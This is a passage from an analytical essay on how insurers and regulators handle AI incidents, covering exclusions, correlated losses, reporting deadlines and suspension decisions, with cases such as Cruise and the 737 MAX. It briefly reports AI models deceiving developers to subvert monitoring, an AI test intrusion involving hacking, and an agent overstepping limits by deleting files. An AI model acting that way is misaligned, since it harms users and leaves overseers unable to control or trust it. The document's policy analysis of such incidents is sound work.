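Many insurers are responding by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. A narrower form for products liability, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for bodily injury or property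 damage "arising out of" generative AI. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have begun adding such exclusions to contracts. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers define AI cover more often through exclusions than through explicit grants of cover.

Under wording this broad, the insurer can refuse a claim by showing only that the injury arose out of generative AI. It doesn't matter whether the model had become more dangerous or had the weakness all along.

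*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, policy types and exclusions. Three people coded each combination as covered, silent, excluded or not addressed, using language models to help find sources. The paper found that insurers specialise, with Munich Re prominent in model performance and others in chatbot errors or copyright. The coding relied on public material, including product pages, and treated a risk as covered if a page named it. The paper calls the result an upper limit on the cover available, because the contracts may promise less.

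### When ten claims are one event

Trout and colleagues conclude in their survey that AI poses only one new kind of problem for insurers, which is that many customers depend on the same few models. They cite a figure of over 80% of business deployments relying on three providers. A faulty release from one of those providers could produce claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week.

Insurance normally works because unrelated losses average out. In the renewal example, chance gives one company's yearly cost a standard deviation of about $71,000. For the average of 100 similar companies it is $7,100, and for 10,000 companies $710. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance each year that a faulty update raises every company's expected cost from $100,000 to $1 million. Xu and colleagues give the variance that remains however many policyholders there are, and its square root is

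$$\sqrt{q(1-q)}\,\big(L_{\text{faulty}}-L_{\text{normal}}\big) = \sqrt{0.05\times0.95}\times\$900{,}000 \approx \$196{,}000,$$

where $q$ is the chance of a faulty update and $L$ the expected cost per company. The expected cost, including that chance, is $145,000, so an insurer that charged only this amount would be ruined by one bad release. It needs large reserves, low limits or insurance of its own.

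To count claims correctly, an insurer has to know what caused them. Suppose ten customers each lose $50,000, and the insurer has reinsurance that pays for losses above $250,000 per event. If the losses are separate events, the reinsurer owes nothing. If one faulty update caused them all, they are a single event of $500,000 and the reinsurer owes $250,000. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to specify in the contract what makes several losses one event.

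The same question affects next year's price. Ten claims from one update count as one event when estimating how often providers release faulty updates, so their classical credibility weight is about 0.03, not the 0.10 that ten separate events would get. If the provider has already reversed the update, the price should hardly change. If the fault is still there, the ten claims are an urgent warning, because more will follow.

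Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at upstream model providers for now, because insurers can't yet cover them safely. They add that insurers can't enforce this exclusion without logs good enough to trace the failure. Anthropic took more than a month to find the server faults of 2025, even with full access to its own systems. An insurer working from a customer's records would have little chance of proving that a particular loss began with the provider.

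### Can insurers discipline AI developers?

Some scholars hope that insurers will make AI safer by acting as private regulators, charging risky companies more and refusing to cover the riskiest. But insurance can also make people careless, because someone else pays for the damage. Trout (2025) asks when the safety gains outweigh this carelessness in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

Insurers have a mixed record on safety. American insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and later an institute that rates the safety of cars. Critics cited by Trout point to insurers that underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to comply superficially and hide information. Trout concludes that insurance is most likely to reduce harm from catastrophic accidents that injure bystanders. Customers leave a company whose product harms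 them, but market pressure does little to protect bystanders. AI developers may also lack the money to pay for a catastrophe, and they are racing for market share.

Trout doesn't expect the market to produce this result without intervention. Trout proposes a legal requirement to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The requirement would bar pure captives, insurers that a company owns to insure itself. According to the paper, Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, didn't fund the research.

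Insurers have almost no claims from catastrophes, so they would have to base premiums on evaluations and inspections. A developer usually knows more about its model than any insurer does, and if insurers can't tell that a new model is riskier, they can't charge more for it. A mutual with only a few members, all building similar models, could also do little to spread losses.

Requiring access to models may be a stronger tool for insurers than price. METR and Redwood's investigators could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion. If developers were legally required to buy insurance, an insurer could make such access a condition of the policy, along with complete logs and the preservation of old models. This would work only if the insurer were willing to refuse cover. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to struggle with losses in the low tens of billions of dollars and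 governments to bear most of the cost beyond that, so the insurer's own stake would also be limited.

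## How regulators decide before the evidence is complete

Unlike insurers, who have to bargain for access to a model, regulators can demand reports and order a product off the market. But they usually have to decide before anyone knows whether the risk has changed. The main laws on AI incidents set reporting deadlines of one to fifteen days, while most of the findings about cause described above took weeks.

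| Rule | Applies from | First report due | What the developer must establish about cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | August 2026, but see below | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A causal link, or its reasonable likelihood |
| EU code of practice (the most capable general-purpose models) | August 2025, for companies that sign it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | That its model was involved, directly or indirectly; the root cause can follow |
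| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Why the event meets the legal definition |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | The same definition as California's |
| US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles | 2021, amended in 2025 | 5 days for serious crashes | Nothing, if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash |

The January date for New York comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

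*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link to its system, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The provider has at most 15, 10 or 2 days from learning of the incident, depending on the type, so it can't delay the report past that deadline to keep investigating. It may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later.

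According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance treats even an indirect causal link as sufficient, and gives the example of an incorrect medical analysis by an AI system. Such a link means only that the system contributed to the harm, so it would exist even if the previous version, or a doctor working alone, would have made the same mistake.

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" comes closer to requiring evidence that risk has risen. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, it covers cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Developers have 15 days to report such an event, but showing that the risk is higher may take much longer. The definition excludes evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour. It is arguable whether the Hugging Face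 intrusion would qualify, since OpenAI had designed that test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

Fifteen days is usually too short to measure a change in risk, though it is long enough to describe an event. If version 5 of the imaginary agent runs 50,000 sessions a week, it will fail about once in fifteen days at the old rate and about twice if the risk has doubled. The company would see two or more failures 29% of the time if nothing had changed and 63% of the time if the risk had doubled. Anthropic published its first explanation of the Claude intrusions after nine days. A report filed then would have met the deadline but included the claim about Claude's beliefs that Anthropic later withdrew.

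### A law with uncertain subjects

According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Digital Omnibus, an amending law adopted in June 2026, postpones the classification rules and main duties for high-risk systems but not Article 73, which is in a different chapter. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and policing, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

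Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats incident reporting as binding since August 2, 2026 for AI in some regulated products. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't yet apply, so a company could argue that the reporting duty in Article 73 binds nobody until they do. The final guidance might have settled this, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated in the summer of 2026, notes that the Commission had not published it.

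Even after 2027, the main duties will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, except for systems meant for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. Whether version 5 is a significant change from version 4 could therefore decide whether the law applies. The duties would probably not cover the imaginary agent either way, since managing a customer's files is not one of the listed high-risk uses.

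### What the reports leave out

To judge whether risk has risen, a regulator needs to know how much each version was used, which version failed, and whether the old version still exists for comparison. None of the five rules guarantees all three. The American crash order has fields for the software version, which companies can ask to keep confidential, but none for the fleet's total mileage. California's reporting form requires only the incident's date, a plain description, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU code requires the model's identity and, eventually, a root-cause analysis covering the inputs and any failed safeguards, but the required contents don't include the amount of use.

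Article 73 requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but doesn't require anyone to keep a working copy. The Digital Omnibus goes further for systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, mainly those built on a general-purpose model by the same company that made the model. The AI Office can order such a company to provide access to the system and to retain all data and documents needed to assess its compliance. If the office reads "data" to include model weights, it could preserve version 4, but only by issuing the order before the company deletes it.

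*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* compares how three incident reporting forms treat cause. The European Commission's draft has open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definitive causes to the final report. The OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology propose detailed categories from the start, such as misuse, human error and model failure. Open questions suit an investigator who knows little on the second day, but the answers are hard to compare across hundreds of reports. The paper attributes the difference to disagreement over whether reports should explain incidents or only flag those that need an investigation.

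Its own proposed form is a sensible compromise. Reporters would have to give the model's version but could answer "unknown" about the cause. They would mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and an identifier would link the first report to later ones. The accompanying guidelines call for tamper-evident logs of every change to a model, its tools and its safety filters. Such logs would have helped in the Claude Code case, where several changes overlapped.

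But the form has no field for exposure. If a regulator received a hundred of these reports, 70 about version 5 and 30 about version 4, the difference would mean a higher risk only if the two versions had similar use. Regulators could fix most of this by also asking how many sessions each version handled over the past three months and whether the company still has a working copy of the previous version. Companies could easily answer both questions, though a raw count of sessions would still mix casual questions with riskier tasks.

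The paper identifies other gaps that affect attribution. The Commission's form has a field for an incident's end date but doesn't specify whether that means the end of the harm or the repair of the system, and an investigator who has the wrong dates will count the wrong sessions. The EU's definition of an incident also covers only harm that has happened, so the reports will omit near misses, which are more common and would reveal a rise in risk sooner. A wider definition would bring in more evidence, but authorities would have more reports to read. Fuller logs also threaten users' privacy, since researchers have sometimes been able to identify people from data that companies had anonymised. The paper presents its proposals as starting points, and nobody has yet tested the form on real incidents.

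### Acting on a one-in-five chance

A regulator's choice to act or wait depends on how likely it is that the risk has risen and how bad each possible mistake would be. Acting on a false alarm needlessly takes away a useful product, while waiting through a real rise in risk lets people come to harm.

Version 5 had two failures in its first week. That record is about 2.4 times as likely if the failure rate has doubled as if it hasn't. If experience with earlier releases suggests that one release in ten doubles the rate, the odds that version 5 did so were 1 to 9 before the failures and are 2.4 to 9 after them, a probability of about 20%.

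The remaining numbers are all invented. A full review will take six weeks. If the rate has doubled, version 5 will cause three extra failures in that time, at $2 million each, or $6 million of harm. Suspending version 5 means sending customers back to version 4, which costs them $600,000 in work that version 4 can't do. If $p$ is the probability that the risk has risen, $H$ the harm that suspension would prevent and $C$ its cost, suspension is right when

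$$pH > C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{H} = \frac{600{,}000}{6{,}000{,}000} = 10\%.$$

If there is a 20% chance that the underlying risk has changed, keeping version 5 has an expected cost of $1.2 million, twice the cost of suspending it. The regulator should therefore suspend it, even though the risk probably hasn't changed. The usual statistical proof would take about 18 weeks, and the review would have ended three months before then.

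Weaker evidence can justify milder measures. In the table, withdrawing the agent's permission to delete files costs customers $120,000 and prevents 80% of the extra failures. A staged return could start with customers who only let the agent read files, because they bear a third of the cost of the suspension but would suffer only 5% of the extra failures.

| Measure during the review | Cost of the measure | Expected cost of extra failures, at 20% | Total | Better than doing nothing above |
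|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | |
| Suspend version 5 for everyone | $600,000 | $0 | $600,000 | 10% |
| Let read-only customers return | $400,000 | $60,000 | $460,000 | 7% |
| Keep version 5 but withdraw deletion | $120,000 | $240,000 | $360,000 | 2.5% |

At 20%, suspension is better than doing nothing, but withdrawing the permission is better than both. The staged return becomes the cheapest choice above about 31%, and full suspension only above about 67%. The staged return lowers the threshold because it starts with the safest customers. Letting back a random tenth of customers would reduce the cost and the benefit of the suspension in the same proportion, leaving the threshold at 10%. The company would also learn little from it, because 5,000 sessions a week would produce only one failure every ten weeks at double the old failure rate.

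Controlled tests can supply evidence faster. Suppose a set of replays gives a result that is four times as likely if the risk has risen as if it hasn't. The probability that the risk has risen then goes from 20% to 50%, and the regulator should let only the read-only customers keep version 5. If the result is instead four times as likely when the risk hasn't risen, the probability falls to about 6%. The regulator should then lift any suspension, but keep the ban on deletion until the review is over.

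The rule also shows why the company's own decision may not be enough. If it has to compensate customers for only a tenth of their losses, its expected cost from waiting never exceeds the $600,000 that a suspension costs, even when it is certain that the risk has doubled. (This assumes the company loses as much from a suspension as its customers do.)

Whether suspending a product reduces harm depends as much on the risk of what replaces it as on the product's own risk. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week and has two or three injury crashes, while human drivers would be expected to have about 15 over the same distance. If an update doubled Waymo's rate, a four-week suspension would cause roughly 39 more injury crashes than leaving the fleet on the road, assuming that people drove the same miles at the human rate. Suspension would reduce injury crashes only if Waymo's rate had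 risen more than 5.6-fold. Instead of suspending the fleet, a regulator could reasonably order Waymo to go back to the old software.

### Cruise and the missing footage

On October 2, 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had knocked into its path. Regulators had little time to measure anything before October 24, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the suspension was a limit on use of the kind in the table.

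The department said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise showed it video of the impact but not of the dragging in a meeting the day after the crash, and the department received the full footage only ten days later. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. The dispute has since largely gone against the company. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

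Based on crash frequency alone, the case for a suspension was debatable, since Cruise estimated that a similar crash would happen only once in 10 million to 100 million miles. But that estimate came from Cruise, and nobody else had the logs. Once regulators had reason to think that the company was withholding evidence, they could not rely on its figures to set a low value for $p$. A failure to disclose is a good reason to act on less evidence, even though it doesn't show that the software has become riskier.

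The suspension also proved hard to reverse. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and in December 2024 General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business. The loss assigned to a suspension in the rule should include the chance that the product never returns.

### Nineteen school buses

In 2025, a pattern of small events was enough for a recall of Waymo's software. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The school district in Austin then reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of those were in November, after Waymo had told the district that software updates would address the problem. This was roughly the same rate as in earlier months, so the updates had not visibly worked.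 In December, Waymo filed a recall to update the software in about 3,000 vehicles.

This pattern was quick to establish for three reasons. The law on stopped buses is simple, so there was little argument about what counted as a violation. The school district kept its own record, so investigators didn't depend on the company. And the violations were common enough to count, whereas a single collision with a child would have left a very wide interval around any estimated rate.

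Waymo's 19 violations don't give a failure rate, because no one knew how many times its cars had met a stopped bus and waited. They also aren't evidence that a software release made the cars worse at this, since the cars may always have had the weakness. NHTSA didn't need to settle that question, because American recall law requires a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, whether the defect is old or new. Regulators can therefore often act on a revealed risk without finding that it has increased. They need to compare versions only when choosing a remedy.

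### Fifteen crashes, and then the second one

The Boeing 737 MAX case shows what can go wrong when a regulator does estimate the risk. On October 29, 2018, a new 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. On November 7, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond, but let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

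In December the FAA completed a formal risk assessment, which a US House committee made public a year later. The assessment estimated that the fleet could have as many as 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. On March 10, 2019, before the fix was ready, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed on March 13.

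The FAA's estimate of fifteen crashes covered several decades of flying by a fleet of thousands of aircraft, which is about one crash every two or three years. The airlines had fewer than 400 of the aircraft at the time. If the risk is proportional to the number of aircraft, the estimate implies only about a 1% or 2% chance of a second crash in the four and a half months that followed. The decision to wait for the fix was therefore defensible if the estimate was right.

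According to the committee, the FAA's estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly, within seconds, to a confusing set of alarms. If one crew in ten would actually have failed, the expected number of crashes was ten times as high, and the chance of a second crash before the fix was between 10% and 20%. The second crash was so unlikely under the FAA's figures that it is strong evidence they were too low.

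The value of the directive to pilots, like that of the limits on use in the invented example, depended on how much harm it would prevent. In that example, withdrawing the deletion permission is better than a full suspension at 20% only if it prevents more than 60% of the extra failures. AI companies often respond to an incident with a new instruction to the model or a warning to users. A reminder about its limits had little effect on Mythos 5 three steps later, so a regulator should want a replay test before accepting an instruction in place of suspension.

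### Should a public body investigate?

In each of these cases, the regulator had to rely partly on evidence from the company it was judging. Some researchers and officials want an independent public body like the NTSB to investigate AI accidents. The NTSB investigates transport accidents but cannot fine or license anyone, and American courts can't use its conclusions in lawsuits over damages. People involved in an accident therefore have less to lose by being frank with it. It also has no past decisions to defend, whereas the FAA had to judge whether the 737 MAX was safe after the crashes, having certified it earlier.

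The strongest argument for such a body is that it would have better access. METR needs each company's consent to investigate, and the outsiders who examined the Hugging Face intrusion couldn't run the main model behind it. A public body with legal powers could set the scope of its own inquiry and order the company to preserve the model on the first day.

An AI investigation body could publish a preliminary report before its final one, as Article 73 of the EU AI Act already allows providers to do. This would help answer the most common objection, that investigations are too slow. The NTSB's final report on Uber's fatal crash took 20 months, and an AI model may be obsolete by then. But its preliminary report came out about two months after the crash and set out what the car had detected and when, without naming a cause. A regulator could have acted on those facts.

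Money and expertise are harder problems. The outsiders at OpenAI depended on the company's computing credits and on one of its models. A public body would need its own computing budget, access to models from more than one developer, and staff whom AI companies would pay far more. It would also see secrets that could help competitors or attackers. AI has no equivalent of the flight recorder, so a new body might find in its first years that the logs it needs don't exist.

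The United States tried something similar for computer security in 2022, when the government created the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the NTSB. The board wrote a severe report on a 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service and concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it. But the board couldn't compel anyone to testify, and critics objected that executives from the security industry sat on it. It also wasn't very independent, since the new administration was able to dismiss its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

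The EU may not need a new agency. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office can inspect companies, appoint independent experts and fine companies that give it misleading information. It can also accept binding commitments from a company and reopen the case if the facts change or the company's information proves false, which is useful when later evidence may overturn a verdict. However, it has up to four months to say whether it will act on a national authority's request, while Article 73 gives national authorities seven days to take appropriate measures after a report. The AI Office also enforces the rules, so companies have more reason to be guarded with it than with the NTSB.

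Regulators can apply the decision rule without a permanent body, but they still need evidence. Abraham and colleagues, who match policy responses to the phases of incident emergence, argue that these decisions cannot wait for perfect data. It would be worth trying a small body that investigates perhaps five serious incidents a year and has the power to preserve models and logs from the first day. The body could leave suspensions and recalls to the regulators, and would give them a value of $p$ that doesn't come from the company.
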